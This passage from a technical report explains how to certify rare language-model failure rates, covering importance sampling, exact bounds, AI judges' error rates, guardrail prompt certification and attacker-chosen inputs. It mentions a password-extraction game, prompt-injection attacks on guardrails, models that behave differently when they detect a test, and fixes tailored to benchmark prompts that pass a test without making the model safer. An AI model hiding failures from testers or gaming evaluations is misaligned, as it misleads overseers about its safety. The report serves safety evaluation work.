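The choice of prompts may explain why the two studies differ. Jones and colleagues generated each set of prompts from a single instruction to one model, while real users write many different kinds. Pernice and Aranguri write in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* that the straight line may reflect how harmfulness varies among the prompts in a dataset more than how a model's outputs vary in a given situation. If so, a developer would have to check the line again for each new source of prompts. Jones and colleagues did not test changes in the prompt distribution, and they note that adversaries may adapt their queries.

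Schwarzer and Niekum argue that if scores on common prompts are little help in predicting scores on rare ones, no forecaster that uses only the common ones can succeed. They therefore change the model instead of the forecaster. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set, forecast the deployment scores from the evaluation scores, and adjust the model to reduce the error.

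Their main language-model test is a game in which the model must not reveal a password. They optimised 0.32% of the prompts to extract it, so an evaluation set of 44 prompts usually contains none of these, while a deployment set of 891 usually contains at least one. On passwords held out from training, the method cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Correcting the forecasts without changing the model cut it by a factor of less than six. A gentler version of the training, applied to the toxic WildChat prompts, improved the forecast for 33 of 40 held-out sets.

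Training a model to be more predictable can make it less safe. In an early version of the password game, training reduced the squared forecast error from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of revealing a held-out password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method prevents this by blocking the parts of each update that would raise a prompt's risk score, and it made the model far less likely to reveal the password.

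This training also requires examples of the rare prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum tested only new prompt sets of the same kinds they had trained on, and the training sets had to be large enough to include the risky kinds. A pocket of risky prompts that is missing from both the training prompts and the evaluation set affects neither the training nor the forecast.

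## Measuring one-in-ten-thousand failures by sampling from a riskier model: importance sampling

Extreme-value forecasts start from the failure probability of each test prompt, and measuring that probability can take thousands of responses. A prompt that fails once in 10,000 responses has a 95% chance of producing no failures in 500. Importance sampling can estimate such a probability from far fewer responses. The tester samples from a riskier copy of the model, modified so that it fails more often, and then corrects for the difference between the two models.

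The correction gives each response y a weight,

w(y) = P_real(y) / P_variant(y),

which is its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the variant. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a tester with full access to both models can calculate each probability by multiplying the token probabilities. The estimated failure probability is the total weight of the failing responses divided by the number of responses drawn.

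Suppose the real model gives one particular harmful answer once in 10,000 responses and otherwise refuses, while the variant gives that answer half the time. The harmful answer has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, and refusals add nothing to the total. The average contribution of a response is therefore 0.5 × 0.0002 = 0.0001, which is the real model's failure probability. The variant's 0.5 cancels out, so the average is the same for any variant that sometimes gives the harmful answer. Statisticians call an estimate unbiased when its average equals the true value.

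The choice of variant affects precision. Here, 500 responses from the variant give a standard error of 4.5% of the true value, while direct sampling would need about five million responses to be as precise. The example is artificial, because a tester who can calculate the weight already knows the failure rate. A real model can word a harmful answer in a huge number of ways, and the tester can calculate the probability of any one wording but can't list them all.

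The ideal variant would produce only failures, in the same proportions as the real model's failures. Every weight would then equal the failure probability, so one response would be enough to determine it. Nobody can build that variant without already knowing how the model fails, so in practice importance sampling reduces the number of responses needed by much less than in the example.

### From rare inputs to rare responses

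Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied how to estimate how often a random input would make a small language model produce a chosen token. The models had one to four layers and always chose the most likely token, so the inputs were the only source of randomness. The true probabilities, measured on about 4.3 billion inputs, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was limited to about 65,000 model runs, too few for direct sampling to produce most of these events even once. Two forms of importance sampling gave the best estimates, ahead of two methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activity.

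Importance sampling works only if the search finds failing inputs. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is practically impossible, so importance sampling would probably estimate that code's probability as zero, even though it is easy to work out by treating the codes as random.

Angell and colleagues keep the prompt fixed and estimate how often a model's response is harmful. Measuring this directly took more than three million responses per model, 10,000 for each of 313 harmful requests. Even Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five models, gave at least one harmful answer to 17.9% of the requests.

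They then drew 1,000 responses per request from a riskier variant of each model. The estimates mostly agreed with those from direct sampling, and importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses to match it. They report that 500 responses are enough to estimate a probability near one in 10,000. The reduction depended on tuning the variant, because one that fails more often also tends to differ more from the real model, which makes the weights more variable.

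The direct measurements are too imprecise to check the lowest estimates. One harmful response in 10,000 gives an exact 95% interval of 0.03 to 5.6 in 10,000, and the comparison left out requests with no harmful responses. Some estimates were far too low to check by direct sampling, such as five in a trillion for one request to Phi-4. The riskiest of 25 ordinary rewrites of that request had an estimate of 1.5 in 1,000. Direct sampling did confirm that rewording affects the risk. With 100 responses per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 11% of a set of original requests and to 61% of their riskiest rewrites.

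Angell and colleagues also forecast the riskiest of n unseen requests. The chance that its failure probability exceeds some level is

1 − F^n,

where F is the share of all requests at or below that level. They cite extreme-value theory, but they estimate F directly from the tested requests instead of fitting a tail. If no tested request exceeds the level, F is 1 and the forecast is zero, however large n is.

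The forecasts were accurate when they used 30% of 7,725 rewrites to predict the other 70%. This was an easy test because the rewrites came from only 309 requests, so a random split would put versions of nearly every request in both sets.

Pernice and Aranguri instead sample from blends of the riskier variant and the real model. They find that the logarithm of the harm rate falls roughly in a straight line as the real model's share rises, and they extend that line to 100% to estimate the real model's harm rate. They tested the method on harmful requests to which Qwen 3 4B gave no harmful answer in 100 responses. It was as good as direct sampling with up to 30 times as many responses at identifying which of these requests would get at least one harmful answer in 100,000 responses. It also beat importance sampling, although their version of importance sampling used an untuned variant. The line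 is not guaranteed to stay straight, so the method gives a forecast rather than a bound.

### Concentrating on the inputs that fail

Testers can also apply importance sampling to inputs without changing the model. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on school mathematics problems built from nine templates, each with about 100,000 versions that differed in names and numbers. The models gave several answers to each version, and the majority answer counted.

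Failures were concentrated in a few versions. In a problem about juggling balls, roughly 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. The method starts by sampling all versions equally. Over ten rounds, it shifts to sampling the names and numbers that appear in failures more often, then weights each result by the version's original probability divided by its new probability.

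For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, importance sampling gave the same precision as uniform sampling with 156 times fewer tests. In every other case the reduction was at most about 17-fold, and often only two- or three-fold. There was almost no reduction on a template where Gemini failed 2.6% of the time and its failures were spread out. The standard errors were mostly around 1% of the estimated failure rate, small enough to separate models that all scored above 99.9%. For example, on one template Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed 0.061% of the time and gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025%.

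The 99% intervals rely on a normal approximation, which can fail when a few large weights dominate. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated each test 100 times and reported only settings in which 98 to 100 of the intervals contained the true rate. They could check this because they had already measured the true rate with a billion simulated draws. A tester who needs importance sampling doesn't know the true rate, so the published intervals are evidence that the method can work, but weaker evidence that a new interval will be correct.

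When a model never failed, the method had no failures to adapt to, so it kept sampling uniformly. For these models, Kim and colleagues reported the exact binomial interval, whose upper end was 5.3 in a million after a million tests.

### When the variant misses a kind of failure

The variant described earlier openly gives a harmful answer half the time, compared with once in 10,000 responses for the real model. The real model might also fail by refusing and then supplying the harmful information anyway. If it does this nine times in 10,000, its total failure rate is one in 1,000. If the variant does it only once in a million responses, each of these failures gets a weight of 0.0009/0.000001, or 900.

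This kind of failure has a 99.95% chance of never appearing in 500 responses from the variant. The estimate is then close to one in 10,000, with a 95% interval of about 0.9 to 1.1 in 10,000, although the true rate is ten times higher. In the one test in 2,000 where such a failure does appear, it adds 900/500 to the estimate, giving an impossible failure probability of 180%. The estimate is still unbiased because these rare, very high results balance the many low ones.

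The weights in this example are heavy-tailed. Long responses make the problem worse because small differences in probability multiply across tokens. If the real model assigns each of 200 tokens a probability 5% higher than the variant does, the response's weight is about 17,000.

The usual bounds do not solve the problem, because Hoeffding's inequality and the betting bounds require a known maximum for a response's contribution, and Cantelli's inequality requires the true variance. A typical sample would show a standard deviation of about 0.0001 for that contribution, when the true value is 0.9. Testers can also check that the weights of all responses, including safe ones, average about 1, but this is unlikely to reveal the missing failures. They account for only 0.0009 of that average, and chance alone moves it by about 0.045 in a sample of 500.

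Direct sampling is much less precise here, but its bound is still valid. A tester who draws 500 responses from the real model has a 61% chance of seeing no failures. If there are none, the exact binomial bound is 0.60%, six times the true rate.

Some newer methods need no riskier variant. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model and repeatedly shifts its sampling towards partial responses that look likely to end in failure. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* adapts techniques from physics and chemistry, and uses eight million generations to study responses with an estimated probability of one in a hundred trillion. Methods that steer the search towards likely failures can still miss a failure that looks harmless until its last few words.

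### What a guarantee costs

Testers can limit the weights by drawing some responses from the real model. If a share λ of all responses comes from it, the overall probability of drawing any response y is at least λ × P_real(y), so no weight can exceed 1/λ. Kim and colleagues do the same with inputs, drawing 10%, 30% or 50% from the original distribution, which caps the weights at 10, 3.3 or 2. In the example above, a 50% share lowers the weight of the missed failures from 900 to about 2.

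Angell and colleagues instead mix the two models' probabilities at each token, which gives a much weaker cap. With equal shares, the cap doubles with every token and reaches 2^200 for a 200-token response. They also consider switching entirely to the real model partway through a response. Switching after ten tokens gives a cap of 2^10, or 1,024.

Once the weights have a known maximum, the Hoeffding, empirical Bernstein and betting bounds apply again. However, a failure that the variant never produces can appear only in the responses drawn from the real model. To have a 95% chance of seeing such a failure if it occurs once in 10,000 uses, the tester needs about 30,000 responses from the real model, just as with direct sampling. That means 60,000 responses in total if half come from the real model, or 300,000 if a tenth do. Importance sampling therefore does not let the tester certify a lower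 failure rate with the same number of responses, unless the tester assumes something about which failures the variant misses.

Guaranteed bounds are tighter, relative to the failure rate, when that rate is higher. Suppose a million draws give an estimate of 0.0614% with a relative standard error of 1.1%, close to the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one template. The table shows the upper end of a 99% interval under different methods.

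| Method | Upper end | Guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, normal approximation | 0.063% | No |
| Importance sampling, half from the original distribution, empirical Bernstein | 0.067% | Yes |
| Importance sampling, a tenth from the original distribution, empirical Bernstein | 0.078% | Yes |
| Direct sampling with 614 failures, exact binomial | 0.068% | Yes |

Most of the advantage over direct sampling disappears once the tester requires a guarantee.

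Another way to limit the weights is to record any weight above 1 as 1, but the bound then applies to an average that can be lower than the true failure rate. In the example, the missed failures would contribute one in a million to the average instead of nine in 10,000.

A tester could also assume a cap on the weight of every possible failing response. If no such weight exceeded 0.0002, multiplying an upper bound on the variant's failure rate by 0.0002 would give a valid upper bound for the real model. With 250 failures in 500 responses from the variant, the result would be about 1.08 in 10,000, far below what direct sampling could certify with 500 responses. But the assumption covers responses that nobody has drawn, so no sample can confirm it. In this example, the failures with a weight of 900 violate it, and the true rate is about nine times the calculated bound.

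### Adding up the failures already found

If a search finds a harmful response that the model gives with probability one in a million, the model's failure probability on that prompt is at least one in a million. Adding the probabilities of other harmful responses to the same prompt raises this lower bound. The bound needs no confidence level because it doesn't depend on a random sample.

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) build the possible responses as a tree, one token at a time, and extend the branches that look most likely to become harmful. Once a partial response is harmful, they count the probability of all its continuations at once. A poor search finds fewer failures, so its lower bound on the probability of harm is closer to zero but still correct.

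In one test, Llama 3.2 3B received a prompt about ways to rob a bank. At a temperature of 0.4, a search using about 1,000 tokens showed that the probability of a harmful response was at least 1.3 in a million. Direct sampling with the same number of tokens found no harmful responses and gave an upper bound of 10% on that probability. The search refutes a claim that the model fails on this prompt less than once in a million responses. The true probability could be much higher, because the search's lower bound doesn't count harmful responses in unexplored branches.

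*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) also adds up the probabilities of safe responses, which gives an upper bound. In its toy example, a model must write a command that lists files, and commands that could delete files or change permissions count as failures. After eight runs of the model, the search has found safe responses with a total probability of 58% and unsafe ones with 9%. The remaining 33% is unresolved, so the failure probability is between 9% and 42%.

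The search always extends the most probable unfinished response. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order can resolve every response above a chosen probability with fewer runs of the model. On 300 prompts designed to elicit insecure code from Qwen3-4B, the search proved that 103 had more than a 10% chance of failure and 54 had at most 10%, but left the other 143 undecided.

These upper bounds are too loose to certify rare failures. With responses of at most 32 tokens, the search resolved every response with a probability above one in 10,000, but an average of 15% of the total probability remained unresolved for insecure code and 18% for toxic text. Certifying a failure probability below one in 10,000 would require the unresolved part to be below 0.01%. On the code prompts, lowering the search's cut-off tenfold took about five times as many runs but reduced the unresolved part by only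 about 40%. Direct sampling could certify a failure probability below one in 10,000 with about 30,000 responses if none of them failed.

Wadhwa and colleagues also use the exact binomial interval to extend their results from 300 sampled prompts to the whole distribution. For insecure code, the method proved 103 of the sampled prompts risky, which gives a 95% interval of 29% to 40% for the share it would prove risky across the distribution. The lower end is also a valid lower bound on the share that are truly risky, but the upper end is not a valid upper bound, because the method left 143 prompts undecided. If all of them were risky, the share in the sample would be 82%.

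## Certification when an AI judge grades the tests

All the bounds so far assume that every pass or failure in the test record is labelled correctly. In large test runs another language model usually assigns the labels, because people can't read hundreds of thousands of outputs. This judge makes two kinds of mistake: it misses some failures, and it flags some harmless outputs. Let d be the share of real failures that it flags (its detection rate) and f the share of harmless outputs that it flags (its false-alarm rate). If the failure rate is p, the judge flags a share of all outputs equal to

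observed rate = p × d + (1 − p) × f.

A bound computed from the judge's labels limits this observed rate, not p.

Suppose a judge catches half of all failures and never raises a false alarm. If the true failure rate is p, the judge flags outputs at a rate of p/2. If it flags none of the answers to AdvBench's 520 prompts, the 0.57% bound applies to p/2, so the bound on p is twice as high, at 1.15%. Certifying a failure rate below 1% takes 598 unflagged outputs instead of 299.

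False alarms matter most when the threshold is low. Suppose the judge catches every failure but also flags 1% of harmless outputs, and the threshold is one in 10,000. In 100,000 outputs, a model that never fails gets about 1,000 flags and a model at the threshold gets about 1,010. Either count typically varies by about 30 by chance, which is more than the difference between them. Subtracting the false alarms works only if testers know the judge's false-alarm rate very precisely. To estimate it with a standard error of half the threshold, they would need about four million human-labelled harmless outputs.

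Rechecking only the flagged outputs takes much less work. If people read every flagged output and count only the failures they confirm, false alarms drop out of the formula and the observed rate becomes p × d, the true failure rate times the share of failures the judge catches. A test of 30,000 outputs would produce about 300 flags to read. If none is a real failure, the exact upper bound on p × d is one in 10,000. Rechecking does not find the failures that the judge missed.

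### How often judges are wrong

Jailbreaks can cause an AI judge to raise many false alarms. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people reviewed 6,642 outputs that one safety judge had flagged, from four models under five kinds of attack, and rated only 1,437 (22%) harmful. Some attacks generate thousands of responses and keep any that the judge flags, so even a low false-alarm rate is likely to produce a false "success".

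Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced subset of these outputs. This result probably understates judges' general accuracy, because one judge had already wrongly flagged every harmless output in the subset. Nobody read the unflagged outputs, so the experiment did not measure how many failures that judge missed.

Other work suggests that misses are common too. On *UDHRBench* (2026), a human-rights benchmark, three judges missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable answers. For one of them, the ratio was at least about 14 to one when its prompt contained no examples. Another judge's safety filter often blocked it from grading answers that violated human rights. Omitting ungraded outputs would remove failures from the record, so a cautious tester should count those outputs as flagged and have people read them.

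Published miss rates can also use the wrong denominator. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a false negative rate of 9.6% for its judge, which is 26 missed failures divided by all 270 outputs that people checked. The other published figures imply that about 195 of the 270 were real failures, so the judge missed about 13% of them. The gap is much larger when failures are rare. A judge that missed all ten failures among 10,000 outputs would have a miss rate of 0.1% by the first calculation and 100% by the second.

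### Known failures are scarce

To bound the detection rate d, testers need outputs they already know are failures. Suppose the judge flags 18 of 20 such outputs, which gives an exact 97.5% lower bound on d of 68%. If a test of 30,000 outputs has no confirmed failures, the 97.5% upper bound on p × d is 1.23 in 10,000. Dividing the second bound by the first gives an upper bound on p of 1.8 in 10,000. Each of the two bounds is wrong at most 2.5% of the time, so the result is wrong at most 5% of the time.

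If the model fails once in 10,000 uses, people would have to label about 200,000 randomly chosen outputs to find the 20 failures. But about 30,000 human-labeled outputs with no failures would be enough to certify the model without a judge.

Testers who assume nothing about the judge's detection rate must also have people read outputs that the judge did not flag. To show that fewer than one in 10,000 of those outputs are missed failures, people must read about 30,000 of them and find no failures. At such low thresholds, a judge therefore saves human work only if testers can learn its detection rate from failures found elsewhere, such as in other models or in deliberate attacks.

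### A corrected threshold

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, combine a small set of outputs labelled by people with a large set labelled only by the judge. The judge also grades the small set, which gives estimates of d and f. They then convert the threshold t for the true failure rate into a threshold for the observed rate,

t′ = f + (d − f)t,

and lower it to allow for chance. The model passes at 95% confidence if the judge flags a smaller share of the large set than

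t′ − 1.645 × √[ t′(1 − t′)/N + t²d(1 − d)/n₁ + (1 − t)²f(1 − f)/n₀ ].

Here N is the size of the large set, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of failures and harmless outputs in the small set. The three terms under the root are the uncertainty in the observed rate, in d and in f.

Feng and colleagues' main example has 100 human labels, 10,000 judge labels and a threshold of 25%. Suppose people find 20 failures among the 100 outputs, and the judge flags 18 of those failures and 8 of the 80 harmless outputs. Then d is 90%, f is 10% and t′ is 30%. The correction lowers 30% to 25.0%, which corresponds to an estimated failure rate of 18.7%. The table compares this with what other methods would require, using their formulas.

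| Method | The estimated failure rate must be below |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 17.9% |
| Judge with estimated error rates | 18.7% |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned version | 20.5% |
| Judge with known error rates | 24.1% |

The 10,000 judge labels barely help, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from estimating d and f on 100 outputs. Feng and colleagues call the difference from the last row the "Oracle Gap" and prove that estimating the error rates always reduces power.

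A poor judge is worse than none. For large samples, they prove that the judge-based test is more likely than human labels alone to pass an acceptable model only when

(d − f)² > [ t²d(1 − d)/p + (1 − t)²f(1 − f)/(1 − p) ] / [ p(1 − p) ].

With a 25% threshold and a true failure rate of 20%, a judge that detects 90% of failures and has a 10% false-alarm rate just meets this condition, but one with 85% detection and 15% false alarms does not. With a 1% threshold and a true failure rate of 0.5%, a judge with 90% detection needs a false-alarm rate below about 0.2%.

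Prediction-powered inference, the third row of the table, starts from the judge's flag rate on the large set and corrects it by the average difference between the judge's labels and people's on the small set, without estimating d and f separately. In the example, the judge flagged 26 of the 100 outputs and people found 20 failures, so the basic version subtracts six percentage points. The tuned version, PPI++, gives the judge's labels less weight when they agree less with people's. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that even the basic version has a smaller variance in large samples than correcting with estimated error rates (*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, 2026). Feng and colleagues also found it usually more powerful in their experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot safety, but they still prefer to estimate d and f because the two numbers help testers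 choose a judge.

### Whether the guarantee holds for rare failures

The theorem in Feng and colleagues' paper limits false certification to 5% plus a remainder of unstated size, which shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of labelled failures (and of the other two sample sizes). This is weaker than the finite-sample error control they describe, which would hold for any amount of data. With a 25% threshold, 100 human labels contain enough failures for the normal approximation to work reasonably well, and false certification stayed near 5% in their experiments. They acknowledge that the approximation may be inaccurate for rare failures and suggest using Clopper–Pearson bounds instead.

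With the same 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels, but with the threshold lowered to 1% and a judge that catches half of failures and raises no false alarms, the false certification rate can far exceed its 5% limit. A model that fails just over 1% of the time passes about 24% of the time. This is because there is a 24% chance that the human-labelled set contains at least one failure and that the judge catches every failure in it. The estimated detection rate is then 100% with an estimated variance of zero, as in the Wald interval, so the formula treats the judge as perfect. The model then passes if the judge flags fewer than 84 of the 10,000 outputs, and the judge flags about 50. More judge labels would not lower the false certification rate.

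Prediction-powered inference does worse in this case. Both versions pass the model whenever the 100 human-labelled outputs include no failure that the judge missed, which happens 61% of the time.

Exact bounds avoid this error but are loose when the human-labelled set contains few failures. If it contains one failure and the judge catches it, the 97.5% lower bound on the detection rate is 2.5%, which makes the bound on the failure rate 40 times as high as it would be with a perfect judge. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) instead restricts the judge's estimated error rates to a plausible range. This makes estimates more accurate on average when labels are scarce, but it introduces some bias and does not restore the guarantee.

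### Borrowing a judge's error rates

Prediction-powered inference needs human labels on a random sample of the tested model's own outputs, which will contain few failures. With the error-rate correction, testers can collect failures separately. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the correction stays unbiased when the human-labelled outputs come from a different distribution, while prediction-powered inference can become biased. This requires the judge's errors to depend only on whether an output is really a failure, not on which model wrote it or how.

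That condition often fails. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two models on biology questions using the same judge error rates for both, and the corrected result favoured the wrong model with high confidence. For one of the judges, d − f was about 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. The correction divides by this difference, so a small value magnifies any error in the estimates.

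When AI judges grade agents, their error rates can also vary with the length of the run. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an earlier analysis in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successful runs among the shortest third, but 18% to 48% among the longest third. In the paper's own partly simulated test of four agents, intervals based on one shared set of judge error rates contained the true success rate 1.6% of the time instead of the intended 95%. When people instead graded a random sample of each agent's runs, the intervals contained the true rate about 94% of the time.

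Ameur and colleagues also give a betting version of this audit, with a guarantee that holds in small samples and allows early stopping. People can check suspicious runs more often, as long as every run has a known, nonzero chance of being selected. For very rare failures, the audit must still include enough unflagged runs to find the failures the judge misses.

Human labels also contain errors. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that comparing a judge with them measures its agreement with people, not its accuracy. Testers can correct for known human error rates if people and the judge make mistakes independently. If both overlook the same subtle failures, the judge's estimated detection rate will be too high.

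### Choosing the best of several guardrails

Testers can improve a judge by rewriting its instructions, but picking the version that scores best on the human labels makes its measured error rates too low. Feng and colleagues therefore require a separate dataset for choosing the judge, or a correction for the number of versions compared.

In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) work out such a correction for guardrails, judges that block or allow each message while a system is in use. They look for the judge instructions that let through the most harmless messages while missing no more than a set share of attacks.

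Choosing the best of several prompts raises the chance of a false certificate, as does publishing only the best of several tests. The union bound limits this chance to the sum of the prompts' separate chances of error, even if their results are not independent. For 90% confidence in a choice among 20 prompts, testers can allow each prompt a 0.5% chance of error, which keeps the total at or below 10%.

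This requires fairly little data. Certifying a miss rate below 10% after observing no misses takes 22 attacks for a single prompt, 51 per prompt for 20 prompts, and 88 per prompt for 1,000 prompts.

The union bound works only if the list of candidates does not depend on the certification data. Jawad and colleagues used 20% of each dataset to write the prompts, 60% to certify them and 20% for a final check. In their simpler method, CPS, an optimiser uses the first part to write 20 prompts. CPS then computes a Clopper–Pearson bound for each prompt on the second part and chooses the passing prompt that allows the most harmless messages.

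A second method, CRISP, uses the certification results to guide further rewriting, so it can't fix the list in advance. It protects the certification data by limiting how much information the search gets from it. For each new prompt, CRISP first computes a bound from the training data. If that bound is higher than the one from the certification data, the check returns only that it succeeded. Otherwise it returns a rounded figure, and each time it does, later checks become stricter, until the search has to stop.

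Jawad and colleagues tested CPS and CRISP in 12 settings, which combined two judge models, two prompt-injection datasets and targets of 10%, 20% and 30%. CPS certified a prompt in eight settings and CRISP in all 12. Every certified prompt met its target on the final test data. With GPT-5.4 mini as the judge on the larger dataset, the original prompt missed 38% of attacks and allowed 93% of harmless messages, while CRISP's prompt for the 10% target missed 1% of attacks and allowed 78% of harmless messages. They then repeated CRISP on 50 random splits with GPT-4o mini. It certified a prompt 49 times at the 20% target and 50 times at 30%, and all 99 prompts met their targets on the test data.

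These targets are high for a safety threshold. Certifying a miss rate below 0.1% for any of 20 prompts would take about 5,300 attacks without a miss, but the largest certification set had only 903. On the smaller prompt-injection dataset, with 149 attacks, the union bound lowers the number of misses allowed at the 10% target from nine to five.

A certification procedure that abstains when no candidate passes keeps its overall error rate low, but the few certificates it issues may be unreliable. *Certified by Abstention* (2026) simulates systems that accept a model's reasoning only when a verifier scores it highly enough. In one setting, the procedure issued a certificate in only two of 20,000 runs. Both certificates were wrong, but two errors in 20,000 runs is well within the permitted error rate.

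### Fixing failures and rerunning the test

The same problem arises when a developer reruns a test after fixing the failures it revealed. Suppose a model fails on 1% of prompts, including five of the 520 in a benchmark. The developer adds a rule that refuses those five prompts word for word. The model now passes all 520, and the exact formula gives a bound of 0.57%, but the failure rate on new prompts is still about 1%. This procedure would certify the model every time instead of 5% of the time. A real fix may generalise better, but the second run can't measure how much better, because the developer designed the fix using the same prompts.

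Testing each version on fresh prompts solves this, as long as the error allowance covers every attempt. With a total allowance of 5%, a developer who plans up to five attempts can give each a 1% chance of error. Certifying a 1% threshold then takes 459 clean prompts per attempt instead of 299. With no limit on attempts, the developer can allow 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second, and keep halving so that the total never exceeds 5%. The first attempt then needs 368 clean prompts, and each later one needs about 69 more than the one before.

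The developer can also reuse the prompts if it learns only whether each version passed. Suppose an outside tester keeps the 459 prompts secret and reports only "fail" until a version passes. When the developer builds a new version, it knows nothing about the prompts except that every earlier version failed. It could therefore have written down the whole sequence of up to five versions in advance, so the union bound applies as it does to a fixed list of guardrail prompts. This guarantee no longer holds once the tester reveals which prompts failed. The developer can still use those prompts to find and fix faults, but it needs new ones to certify the repaired model.

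## Failures chosen by an attacker or hidden by the tested model

Even with fresh prompts and a perfect judge, the bound applies only to the distribution that the testers sampled. In real use, an attacker may choose inputs because they make the system fail, and the system may behave differently when it detects a test. In both cases, the failures occur under conditions that the tests rarely cover.

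### Why clean tests do not limit an attacker

A test of 3,000 prompts that records no failures gives a 95% upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. Such a test usually can't distinguish a chatbot that never fails from one that fails on every prompt an attacker sends. Suppose the attacker sends only inputs from a set R, which turns up once in a million test prompts, and the second chatbot fails on every input in R and nowhere else. The test misses R entirely 99.7% of the time, and the two chatbots then produce identical records.

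Against this attacker, the second chatbot's failure rate is 100%, so a valid 95% bound on that rate must equal 100% in at least 95% of its tests. Only 0.3% of its tests include an input from R, so at least 94.7% of its tests have no input from R and still give a bound of 100%. The first chatbot produces the same records without R just as often, so its bound must also be 100% at least 94.7% of the time, although it never fails. More testing doesn't help, because the same argument applies to a rarer R. This is the Bahadur–Savage argument about uncapped losses, with a rare input in place of a rare loss.

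When inputs are free text, sets like R always exist. A 20-word message drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10^80 possible versions, and a test can sample only a tiny fraction of them. Researchers who study attacks look for such sets and often find them. Angell and colleagues found that even ordinary rewordings can make harmful answers much more common.

An attacker's choice of failures doesn't invalidate the bound unless it changes the distribution. Suppose an attacker places failures anywhere among yesterday's million conversations, and auditors then draw 3,000 at random and find no failures. They can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of yesterday's conversations failed, because the attacker couldn't know which ones they would draw. But the audit comes after the harm, covers only yesterday, and works only if the auditors can recognise a failure. *What Anthropic’s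 Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, argues for a shift in this direction, from testing before release towards staged deployment and live monitoring.

Testers can also sample attackers. If each attack campaign counts as one trial and 59 independent campaigns all fail, the upper bound on a campaign's chance of success is 5%. This bound applies only to attackers drawn from the same pool, with the same tools and time, so it doesn't cover someone who later uses a new technique.

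### Two limits that restore a bound

A bound on the failure rate in testing carries over to deployment if there is a limit on how much the two input distributions can differ. If input x has probability T(x) in testing and D(x) in deployment, and the model fails on it with probability p(x), then the failure rate is the sum over all inputs of T(x)p(x) in testing and of D(x)p(x) in deployment.

One possible limit is on the ratio. If no input is more than B times likelier in deployment than in testing, then D(x) ≤ B × T(x) for every x, and

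deployment failure rate ≤ B × test failure rate.

With B = 50, a bound of 0.1% becomes 5%.

Another is on the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of inputs. If that distance is at most δ, moving from testing to deployment can shift at most a share δ of all uses onto failing inputs, so

deployment failure rate ≤ test failure rate + δ.

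With δ = 0.05, a bound of 0.1% becomes 5.1%. The two results are nearly equal here, but more testing would affect them very differently.

| Clean tests | Bound for the test distribution | If no input is over 50 times likelier | If total variation is at most 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% | 5.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.5% | 5.01% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.05% | 5.001% |

A developer could meet a 1% threshold under the ratio limit with about 15,000 tests without a failure, but no number of tests would be enough under the total variation limit.

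Somebody who controls the inputs could justify a limit on the ratio. Suppose a banking assistant accepts only 50 fixed requests and the testers try each one equally often. Each request then makes up 2% of the tests and at most 100% of use, so the ratio never exceeds 50. The 5% bound holds even against an attacker who sends only the worst request. For free text, a developer can compare how common each topic is in tests and in logs, but an attacker also chooses the wording within a topic, and the logs don't limit that choice. The cut-offs that Kotte moved between datasets were not supported by any such limit, and they mostly missed their targets.

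A total variation limit suits a company that knows how much of its traffic is unusual. If 95% of uses come from the same source as the tests and the other 5% could be anything, the distance is at most 0.05. Identity checks and usage caps might support the 5% figure. The resulting bound still averages over all users, and the system could fail every time in the unusual 5% of uses.

Comparing samples alone cannot give the limit, because two samples of 3,000 free-text prompts will share almost no prompts word for word, whether they come from the same distribution or completely different ones.

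### Allowing for errors in a simulation

Reeb, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of Composite Systems by Discrepancy Propagation*, rule out total variation for this reason and use the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance that can be estimated from samples. It compares the averages of smooth functions under the two distributions. The researchers, who work at Bosch, wanted to bound the failure probability of a machine made of several components. They had a simulation of the whole machine but real measurements only of each component by itself.

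The method goes through the components in order, starting with a limit on the distance between real and simulated inputs. At the first component, it weights the recorded pairs of real inputs and outputs, keeping the weighted inputs within that limit of the simulated ones. It chooses the weights that put the outputs farthest from the simulated outputs, and that distance becomes the limit for the next component. After the last component, it looks for the highest failure probability that any output distribution within the final limit could have.

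Reeb and colleagues tried this on eight benchmark problems, each with a true failure rate of 1%. They ran each problem five times under each of four conditions, so every percentage in the table comes from 40 runs. A bound below 1% counts as invalid.

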